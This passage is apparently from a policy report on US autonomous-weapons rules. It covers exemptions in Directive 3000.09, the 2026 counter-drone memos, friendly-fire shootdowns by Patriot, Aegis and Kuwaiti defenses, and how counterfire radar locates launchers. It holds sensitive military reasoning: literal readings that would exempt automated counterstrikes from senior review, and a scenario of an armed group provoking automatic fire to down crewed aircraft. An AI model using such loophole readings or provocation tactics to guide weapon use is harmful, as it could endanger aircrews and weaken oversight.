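Ordinary reviews of counter-drone defenses are also getting faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these weapons on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it calls for legal reviews within ten days after lawyers receive the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to give interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The Pentagon said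 the memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons in operations. That November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy" of the memo.

Faster approval shortens the time a base is exposed to drones without a working counter-drone gun. But US policy allows supervised guns that shoot down drones to skip senior review, so the shortened reviews may be the main checks on these guns before soldiers use them.

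### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the original directive in November 2012. It already exempted semi-autonomous weapons, supervised interception and non-lethal attacks on equipment, but its wording differed in ways that affect what a machine may shoot at and what it may defend.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets of supervised interception | Anything except humans | Materiel |
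| Defense of installations | Manned installations | Installations with personnel, including defense by a networked weapon somewhere else |
| Defense of crewed platforms | Onboard weapons | Onboard or networked weapons |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for autonomous lethal weapons | Exempt if an operator supervises the weapon and it engages materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
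| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot waive the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

The 2012 text explicitly barred exempt interceptors from "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text has much the same effect because it allows them to target only materiel. Under either version, a supervised gun that targeted a mortar's crew would not be exempt. One that targeted an incoming crewed aircraft might be, even though a hit would kill people.

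Networked defense is a larger change. In 2012 the exemption covered static defense of an installation and onboard defense of a platform. The 2023 text adds weapons located away from what they defend. A gun two kilometers from a base can protect it using the base's radar, and one ship can shoot down a missile heading for another. This makes military sense, because the weapon closest to an incoming missile may not be at the place under attack. It also weakens "local" as a limit, since the defended place can be far from the weapon. The word "intercept" still limits the exemption, so spreading weapons over a larger area doesn't exempt attacks on launchers.

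The 2023 text also replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised" and dropped "human" before "operator" in several definitions. A supervised weapon still needs a human supervisor, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

Dropping the rule on lost communications had a smaller effect than it may appear from the table. Under the 2012 text, an armed drone whose operator chose its targets could not start choosing its own when the radio link failed. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover any weapon that the military intends to act autonomously in some mode. A drone designed to hunt for new targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it would still need senior review unless another exemption applied. The older rule was clearer for designers, though, because it specifically prohibited this behavior.

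### Defending an uncrewed boat

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3), which has no counterpart in the 2012 directive, exempts supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. It omits the terms "intercept" and "local defense", as well as the requirement for a time-critical or saturation attack.

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat carries an automatic gun, and a truck on the shore fires rockets at the boat. Shooting down the rockets is clearly exempt if an operator supervises the gun. But the truck is materiel, and destroying it would also defend the boat. Read literally, the clause might let the gun find the truck and fire at it without senior review.

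The wording of the neighboring clause supports this reading, since lawyers often assume that drafters who include a limit in one clause and omit it from the next did so for a reason. The directive's flow chart makes the same distinction. To be exempt, weapons that defend crewed platforms and installations must be responding to a time-critical or saturation attack, while weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles need only be supervised and anti-materiel.

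The literal reading, however, would exempt many of the attacks that senior review is meant to examine. Any missile launcher or air-defense radar can threaten a drone flying over enemy territory. If destroying a threat at its source counts as "defending" the drone, the drone could attack one launcher after another, and each attack would be exempt. A military could also send a cheap drone close to an enemy position, wait for someone to fire at it, and let a machine destroy the launcher.

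It would also give an uncrewed boat more freedom to act automatically than a warship full of sailors, although losing the boat does less harm. In the earlier decision rule, delaying a counterstrike did 10 invented units of harm, and the highest acceptable chance of error was about 1%. If the delay risks only an uncrewed boat, the harm might be 1 unit. The highest acceptable chance of error then falls to about 0.1%, which makes the argument for letting a machine fire back much weaker.

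It is more sensible to read "defending" narrowly, as stopping whatever is on its way to the vehicle. That reading avoids these results and fits the other exemptions better, but the clause's wording doesn't require it. The Pentagon could settle the matter by adding "intercept". Even on the broad reading, the clause would remove only senior review. A commander would still need legal authority to attack the truck, and the weapon would still need testing and legal review.

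The Pentagon's plans may make this ambiguity more important. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo about a new military command for uncrewed weapons and vehicles. The command's mission is to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and it is supposed to start operating by October 1, 2027. More uncrewed boats and vehicles would mean more weapons that could qualify for an exemption whose wording doesn't include "intercept".

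### Six weapons, classified

The table shows how the 2023 directive applies to six simplified cases. In each case, the weapon works only as described, and no earlier approval or waiver covers it.

| Weapon | Classification | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supervised gun shoots down mortar shells over a staffed base by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Exempt, under 1.2.d.(2) |
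| A radar proposes a launch point, an officer selects it, and a gun fires at it | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt, under 1.2.d.(1) |
| The same radar and gun find launchers and fire at them unaided | Autonomous weapon | Required, but the weapon is not banned |
| A supervised gun shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed boat | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Exempt, under 1.2.d.(3) |
| A jammer automatically disrupts the radio links of incoming drones | Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Exempt, under 1.2.d.(4) |
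| Software automatically attacks the computer that a cyberattack seems to come from | Cyberspace capability | The directive does not apply |

When the radar calculates a possible launch point, whether the system counts as semi-autonomous depends on the officer. A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and prioritize possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator controls the decision to select each target. The directive does not specify how long the officer must think or what evidence the officer must see. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Reviewers would then examine how the software found the launch point and presented it to the officer, as well as who approved it.

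If the radar and gun fire at launchers that no officer has selected, they need both approvals. The officials could grant them, because the directive does not prohibit autonomous counterstrikes outright. Tan thinks the US military does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though he adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. Outsiders cannot easily check, because DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

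Firing ordinary shells probably wouldn't exempt such a gun from the directive, even though the directive does not apply to "unguided munitions". A shell can be unguided while the system that aims and fires it selects the target, which makes that system an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx, one of the best-known automatic defenses, also fires unguided rounds, and it would not need the exemption for supervised interception if those rounds took the whole gun outside the directive.

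The exemptions extend beyond interception. Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, whether or not the target is heading for the defended place. A jammer that automatically disrupted the radio at the drone pilots' control station could therefore also qualify. This would be a mild form of automated counterstrike, because it would attack the controllers' equipment. The clause doesn't require an operator to supervise the jammer, but the directive's general rules on human judgment still apply.

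The directive does not cover automated cyber replies, so they do not have to follow its rules on testing and human judgment, although other policies and the law may restrict them. A gun that is exempt from senior review still has to follow those rules.

### "Anything firing from this area"

An officer under repeated mortar fire might mark a patch of woods on a map and order the gun to fire at anything that shoots from there in the next hour, rather than approve each launch point. If the launchers in the woods counted as a "specific target group" that the officer had selected, the gun would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

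An order to strike "anything firing from this area" probably doesn't select a specific target group, because such a group has to consist of particular targets, and the order describes a class defined by behavior and place. When the officer gives the order, nobody knows how many launchers there will be or whose they are, and some may not have arrived yet. The machine identifies each target later, which is what makes it autonomous. The boundary on the map still helps meet the directive's requirement that weapons finish engagements within the area their commander intended, but it only limits where the machine may select targets.

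The order would be easier to defend if a drone had just found four rocket trucks in the woods and the officer ordered strikes on those four. They are a particular group, even if the gun selects which one to hit first. But the trucks may move before they are hit. Tan raises this problem with a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. He concludes that the Pentagon has not explained how tightly a specific target group must be defined.

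Rocket launchers make the problem worse, because a crew may fire and leave within minutes. If a different truck then enters the woods and fires, a radar that tracks only the rocket's path may not be able to distinguish that truck from the original four. The officer's order would gradually become permission to fire at anything in the woods, without any change in its wording.

### The waiver for urgent need

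The Pentagon can waive senior review in a war, even for a weapon that clearly requires it. Under paragraph 4.2, any of the officials who conduct the review can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in "cases of urgent military need". For example, the Pentagon could use a waiver to send an automated counterfire system to a base under heavy bombardment without either of the usual approvals.

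Under the 2012 version of the policy, the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version omits this exception, but another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. On the most natural reading, lawyers still have to review a weapon that receives a waiver.

The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for waivers or require the Pentagon to announce them. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026.

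### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Tan described the update as still pending on July 24, and the 90 days ran out on September 3.

A search of public sources up to December 2 found no version of the directive later than the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline with a text that the search did not find, but there is no public evidence that the exemptions for interception and for uncrewed vehicles have changed.

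NSPM-11 gives little guidance on these exemptions because it does not mention senior review, interception or counterstrikes. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could support broader exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be controllable and to respect the chain of command, which could support keeping a human order before a counterstrike. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. An automatic weapon meets that definition if a person watches it and can switch it off, even if that person orders none of its shots.

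The update could therefore leave the interception clause unchanged and still change the treatment of counterstrikes. If the Pentagon exempted every supervised autonomous weapon, a machine that fires at launchers would need no senior review as long as someone could stop it. Adding "intercept" to the clause on uncrewed vehicles would narrow the exemption. Tan wants the Pentagon to keep the basic definitions and clarify how they apply to target groups and to AI software that plans attacks.

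Some senators want Congress to pass its own rules for autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for how the Pentagon reviews and verifies these weapons. On June 8, Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, *S. 4697*, on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could not repeal a law, though it can rewrite its own directive or waive parts of it.

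### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so the main source for its contents is the account by Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it. The only public edition dates from 2018.

The idea of AI that initiates actions while people monitor it comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to Bloomberg, the document also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. In a counterstrike, software could start the attack on a launcher without waiting for an officer's order, while the officer watches and can stop it.

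The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says that AI in targeting raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames.

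The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets also said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This seems to conflict with the automatic modes of air defenses, but the official may not have counted those weapons as AI, or may not have counted each interception as a critical operational decision. When the Pentagon updated the directive in 2023, an official told Garamone that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

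The official's statement describes current practice, while the new chapter is about possible future weapons. The doctrine does not replace the 2023 directive. Under that directive, a weapon that chose and fired at enemy launchers while an officer watched would still be autonomous. It would need senior review unless the Pentagon granted a waiver or accepted the broad reading of the clause on uncrewed vehicles.

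## Automatic interception in service and its errors

Armed forces have used automatic interceptors for more than forty years. Crews have stopped many missiles and rockets with them, but have also mistakenly shot down aircraft with people aboard. These errors weaken one premise of the argument for automatic interception, that a mistake usually wastes only an interceptor.

### How crews share the work with the machine

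In automatic mode, a crew makes most of its decisions before a target appears. It sets the conditions an object must meet, such as speed, height and direction, and the sectors into which the weapon may fire. The computer compares each track with those conditions and fires when one matches. The crew can still stop it if someone notices a mistake in time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from a US advocacy group, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The general arrangement is public, but militaries keep the exact settings secret.

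Phalanx is the most self-contained of these weapons, with the gun and its search and tracking radars on one mount. In automatic mode, the computer picks a target, fires, checks whether the target is still coming and turns to the next one. Sailors choose automatic or manual fire beforehand, and block off directions in which the gun must not shoot. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, the current version needs no human permission to shoot at objects that approach rapidly.

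Helicopters and transport aircraft fly in the same airspace as incoming shells over a base with C-RAM, which is a good reason to have an operator certify each target. As a second check, the software automatically holds fire near friendly aircraft, even if the operator is looking at something else.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can direct missiles against several targets at once. Its crew writes if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. A rule might cover anything that flies low and fast toward the ship and doesn't answer an identification signal. Depending on the setting, the computer alerts the crew to a matching object, recommends firing or launches a missile itself. Sailors can also block every launch with a switch.

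Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the battery launches unless an operator stops it. In both modes the computer classifies objects by how they fly and whether they answer a coded radio query. It also predicts where a ballistic missile will land. A US Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that in 2003 Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

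Israel's Iron Dome routinely selects which rockets to intercept. Officers mark the areas they want to protect, and the computer assigns interceptors only to rockets heading for them, which saves interceptors when many rockets arrive together. Public descriptions differ on whether a soldier approves every launch or supervises a battery that launches by itself.

The table gives rough times for assumed attacks, ignoring air resistance and the time that the interceptor needs to reach its target.

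| System | Crew's control once a target appears | Assumed attack | Time before impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx | Hold fire | Missile 2 km away at 300 m/s | about 7 seconds |
| C-RAM | Certify the target or hold fire | Mortar shell detected while still climbing | about 20 seconds |
| Aegis | Approve or cancel a launch, or block all launches | Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s, just over the horizon | about 90 seconds |
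| Patriot | Approve or stop a launch, depending on the mode | Ballistic missile in the last 50 km of its path | about 30 seconds |
| Iron Dome | Approve or stop a launch, depending on the mode | Rocket fired from 40 km away at 45° | about 90 seconds from firing |

### A catalogue of 28 air defenses

*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) is the widest public survey of automation in air defence, and it supplied the data for Watts and Bode's argument about meaningless human control. It covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated, including Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis but not Iron Dome. Each entry lists what the weapon can shoot at, which functions are automatic and, where known, how fast it responds.

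The Dutch Goalkeeper gun automatically handles every step from detecting a target to destroying it and choosing the next one. It reportedly responds in five to six seconds and can track up to 30 objects. The French Crotale NG missile system responds in about six seconds, and Watts and Bode describe its operator's role as a "time-restricted veto". If the response time runs from detection to the first shot, an operator has about six seconds at most to read the screen, decide whether to trust it, and intervene. In automatic mode, Russia's AK-630M naval gun needs people mainly to load its ammunition belts.

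Watts and Bode relied on open sources, many of them manufacturers' marketing, and they warn that these are often vague and sometimes contradictory about autonomy. They also could not see the crews' rules of engagement. Their catalogue is therefore better evidence of the weapons' capabilities than of how commanders allow them to be used.

Even so, its lists of targets include more than munitions. Goalkeeper is designed to hit aircraft and fast boats as well as anti-ship missiles, and Crotale NG to hit aircraft as well as bombs and missiles. Automatic interception therefore cannot be considered safe on the grounds that it only hits munitions. A radar measures how an object moves and reflects radio waves, and cannot detect whether anyone is inside.

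The Russian state exporter advertises an upgraded AK-630M for use against missiles, aircraft and helicopters, and also against troops and "firing points on the shore". Returning fire at those points would be a counterstrike. According to one of the catalogue's sources, sailors can direct the gun from optical posts when they fire at shore targets. The same gun can therefore intercept automatically and return fire under a person's direction.

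In their study based on the catalogue, Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, besides the ability to abort. An operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output rather than simply trust it. They add that strict training is necessary but not sufficient. Three incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what can happen when these conditions are not met.

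### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at almost 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a series of failures, several of which were harmless on their own.

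The first was in Patriot's software, which classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough for a jet descending toward the battery to match. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

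The battery then queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio signal, but received no reply. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that its crew was not warned about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, which might have provided a second check, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded.

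The crew couldn't easily ask anyone else because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, says the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. The British summary gives the time as about a minute.

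The computer identified the Tornado as a threat, but the crew decided to launch. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed it to fire in self-defense. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, since the battery appeared to be the target.

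The crew fell short of the conditions that Bode and Watts set because it knew little about the system's weaknesses, had a poor view of the airspace and had no strong habit of questioning the screen. The crew could withhold fire but had almost no information to suggest that it should.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

On April 2, 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile.

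Agreement among three groups of soldiers is strong confirmation only if each group had its own evidence. If they saw tracks from the same kind of software, or passed tracks to one another, all three could easily repeat the same mistake. Another news account, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, though the investigation's public summary gave no details.

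The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the war. Its unclassified summary indicates that the system had classified White's jet as a ballistic missile. The operators accepted that classification, but the public findings don't establish whether a soldier ordered the launch or the battery launched in automatic mode.

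In the third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, the Salt Lake Tribune reported. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the attack hit a radar. All three deaths that the board counts occurred in the other two incidents.

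This time a person chose the wrong target. His attack was also a small counterstrike, because he detected what seemed to be the start of an attack and hit its apparent source, although the Patriot had not fired. An interceptor system's radar can provoke an attack by tracking a crewed aircraft, even if the system's operators never launch anything.

### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The board judged Patriot "a substantial success" against missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas assigned to them. Data from other sensors supported the success of eight interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

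The board named three shortfalls behind the incidents with friendly aircraft. First, encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the support to fix it. Second, air defenses shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Third, Patriot's protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but it did not fit a war in which operators faced nine missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

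A system that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still be wrong dangerously often when it fires. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But the board's summary describes only 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of aircraft, so about 18% were mistakes. Adding friendly flights raises that percentage even if the software gets no worse. The board estimated that with about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of chances for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft.

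Of the ten objects that the system identified as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The summary mentions only one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. These counts are too small to give reliable error rates, but they suggest that crews should not have trusted the two classifications equally.

The board recommended fixing IFF, sharing more information and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted a protocol with more "operator oversight and control", supported by new software, displays and training. An approval button alone would not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to launch.

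CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the Patriot cases to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes in how the military buys and develops software, and groups these cases with the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Engineers had set the broad criteria for classifying a target as a missile long before the Tornado appeared, and the crew could not change them in a minute.

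### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea on the night of December 21, 2024. The cruiser, the Aegis ship USS Gettysburg, was coordinating air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Earlier that night, American jets had struck targets of the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. As the last jets returned, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s.

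Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports no deaths or major injuries. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

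The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to shoot. The ship's displays had labeled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and people on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed. One jet looked to them like a Houthi anti-ship missile. The investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, concluded that his decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

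Much of that information never reached him in usable form. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and jets share their positions, had failed repeatedly. Landing its helicopter had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the group.

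Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, but according to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting flaws in Aegis. The case shows that a human decision can fail for much the same reasons as an automatic one when both depend on the same faulty displays. Because a person chose the target, the shootdown is not evidence against automatic mode.

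### Kuwait, March 2026

In the clearest officially confirmed error of the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwait, a US ally, shot down three US F-15E fighters on the morning of March 2, local time. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had fired by mistake, according to Fox News' *3 US warplanes shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses, pilots bail out* (2026), and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. All six crew members ejected and survived. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that one of the pilots lost another jet about a month later, to a surface-to-air missile over Iran.

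In their first statements, the two governments did not identify the weapon that hit the jets or say whether a person or a machine had targeted them. Both said they were investigating the cause. The case confirms that defenders still mistake crewed aircraft for threats during a mixed attack, but it is not evidence for or against automation until the governments publish their findings.

Early in the same war, US defenses failed to intercept an Iranian drone, which killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. An Army inquiry found that the drone had evaded defense systems, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Automatic fire might not have saved the soldiers, because a gun can't shoot at a drone its sensors miss. But deaths like these explain why commanders want defenses that react faster.

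### More automatic fire at drones

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, argued for more automation at a symposium in August 2025. He wanted a system that could tell threats from other objects, identify them positively and then "auto-select the right interceptor". According to Defense One, he expected enemy drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defenses. He also said using more sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than relying on autonomous weapons alone.

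Choosing the interceptor is different from choosing the target. If an officer has already selected a drone as the target, a computer that recommends a cheap gun over an expensive missile saves time and money and leaves the decision to fire with the officer. Gainey's proposal goes further when it has the system also identify the threat and fire without a person.

The Marine Corps has begun training with the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a vehicle-mounted weapon that could move toward automatic interception. It combines radar, cameras and a jammer with missiles and a 30 mm gun, and it can track threats much faster than a person can. In March 2025 the defense company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give MADIS more autonomy and a small drone that attacks incoming drones.

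The Pentagon's recent orders mostly concern how soon soldiers get such equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo of September 28, 2026 addressed delays in radio-frequency approvals as well as speeding up legal and safety reviews. The memo also called for a single process to approve tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months. It requires reviewers to treat their own delays as operational risks.

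The corrected memo of November 5 applies the same pressure to individual requests. According to Vincent, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. This gives them a reason to approve requests, but approving the use of a jammer at a base does not authorize the jammer to select its own targets, and none of the reported provisions gives a machine new authority to fire.

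Faster approval can still affect human control indirectly. ARI argues that designers largely set the conditions for oversight before a weapon reaches its operators, so it wants certification to show how and when a system is likely to fail before the Pentagon awards a contract. If a rushed review misses a confusing display or a classifier that mistakes light aircraft for drones, operators have to deal with the flaw when they use the weapon.

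Small drones are among the better targets for automatic fire because nobody is on board. Shooting down a quadcopter flying at a base is more like intercepting a mortar shell than a crewed jet such as a Tornado, provided that the sensors can tell it from a helicopter and the gun's rounds fall somewhere safe. The case for automatic fire is weaker against large drones, which are easier to mistake for crewed aircraft because they can fly at the same speeds and heights.

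### When the target carries people

The mistaken shootdowns of 2003, 2024 and 2026 happened within one military or between allies, and the side that lost aircraft did not retaliate. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026) reports that US Central Command, after losing three fighters, said it was "grateful for the efforts of the Kuwaiti defense forces". A hostile neighbor would be less likely to accept that such a shootdown was an accident.

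Suppose country A's missile battery is in automatic mode during a rocket attack. A transport aircraft from country B, carrying 30 soldiers, strays toward the battery with a broken transponder, and the battery shoots it down, killing the soldiers. A has only intercepted an object flying toward its base, but B's leaders have to decide whether A meant to kill their soldiers, and they may order a strike on the battery. In this case the interception is as dangerous as a mistaken counterstrike, because it gives B the same reason to retaliate.

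A third party, such as an armed group, could make such an accident more likely by firing rockets at A while B's aircraft were nearby, hoping that A's crew would switch to automatic mode. The software would correctly identify the rockets as targets, and the group would only need a crewed aircraft to meet the same targeting conditions for a few seconds.

The risk of escalation therefore depends heavily on what the target might be. Mortar shells and quadcopters cannot carry a pilot, so a machine can engage them with little risk of killing anyone in the air. An unidentified object descending at 18,000 feet might have a crew, so a person should decide whether to fire if there is time. That person would still rely partly on software, which can misidentify the target, as when Patriot classified White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

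The earlier decision rule assigned 1,000 units of harm to wrongly shooting down a crewed aircraft and 100 to delaying a necessary interception. If 2 of every 11 engagements would be mistakes, as in 2003, waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile under that rule only if the operator catches more than about 45% of the false alarms. This threshold is rough, because the harm values are invented and the error rate comes from a tiny sample. But an operator who has only the same information as the computer, and has learned to trust it, may well catch fewer than that.

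Other precautions reduce mistakes without relying on quick human judgment. Commanders can keep automatic fire out of the corridors returning aircraft use, and can switch it off when there are many flights and few missiles. Engineers can tighten the criteria to fit the weapons the enemy has. During a saturation attack, commanders may have to accept more risk to aircraft, but they can reduce it by moving flights away before turning on automatic mode. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised interception does not require a separate human order for targets that may have people on board, because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

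## Locating and firing on the launch site

Intercepting a shell leaves the mortar that fired it intact. Radar estimates the mortar's position, and that estimate passes through computers and soldiers before a gun fires back. The case for requiring a human to order the counterstrike depends on what those soldiers can find out in the time they have.

### Extending the path back to the ground

A counterfire radar sweeps a beam just above the skyline. When an object rises through the beam, the radar checks that it is moving like a shell or rocket and tracks it. A computer then calculates the launch point from the track. The US Army's current counterfire radar is the AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, which a crew of five operates from trucks.

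The method works because an ordinary shell cannot steer. After it leaves the barrel, only gravity and the air act on it, so a computer can work out the rest of its path from the part that the radar observes. Errors come from what the computer has to assume about the unobserved part.

A short track is one source of error. Take the mortar shell from the earlier example, which the radar caught 10 seconds after launch. Suppose the radar fixes the shell's position twice, five seconds apart, and each fix is off by 10 meters, in opposite directions. The computed speed is then off by 4 meters per second. Over 10 seconds that adds 40 meters to the 10-meter error in the first fix, so the computed launch point is 50 meters off. With only two seconds between the fixes, the launch point is 110 meters off. A real radar takes many fixes and averages them, but a shorter track gives it fewer to average.

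Wind pushes a shell sideways. If a crosswind has given the shell a sideways speed of 2 meters per second after 10 seconds, the shell has drifted about 10 meters. A computer that assumes still air will treat that speed as constant for all 10 seconds, trace the shell back 20 meters sideways, and place the launch point about 10 meters to one side of the mortar.

The computer also needs the height of the ground where the path ends. If its map gives that height wrong by 50 meters, the calculated launch point of that steeply fired shell moves by about 40 meters. For a rocket fired at 20 degrees, it moves by about 137 meters, because the path meets the ground at a shallower angle.

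Some shots never give the radar a usable track. In *Tackling Complex Problems*, Avery and Shaw analyzed a 2014 Army test in which crews fired 2,873 projectiles past Q-53 radars. High shots were easier to detect than low ones, which stay near the ground and often behind hills. When the radar searched in all directions, its chance of detecting an artillery shell fired at 30 degrees dropped sharply once the gun was about 12 kilometers away.

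The method assumes that a shell follows a ballistic path, but a guided shell can steer away from one. If it starts steering after the radar has finished tracking it, only the predicted impact point is wrong. If it has already changed course when the radar picks it up, the calculated launch point is wrong too. A rocket causes similar errors while its motor is burning.

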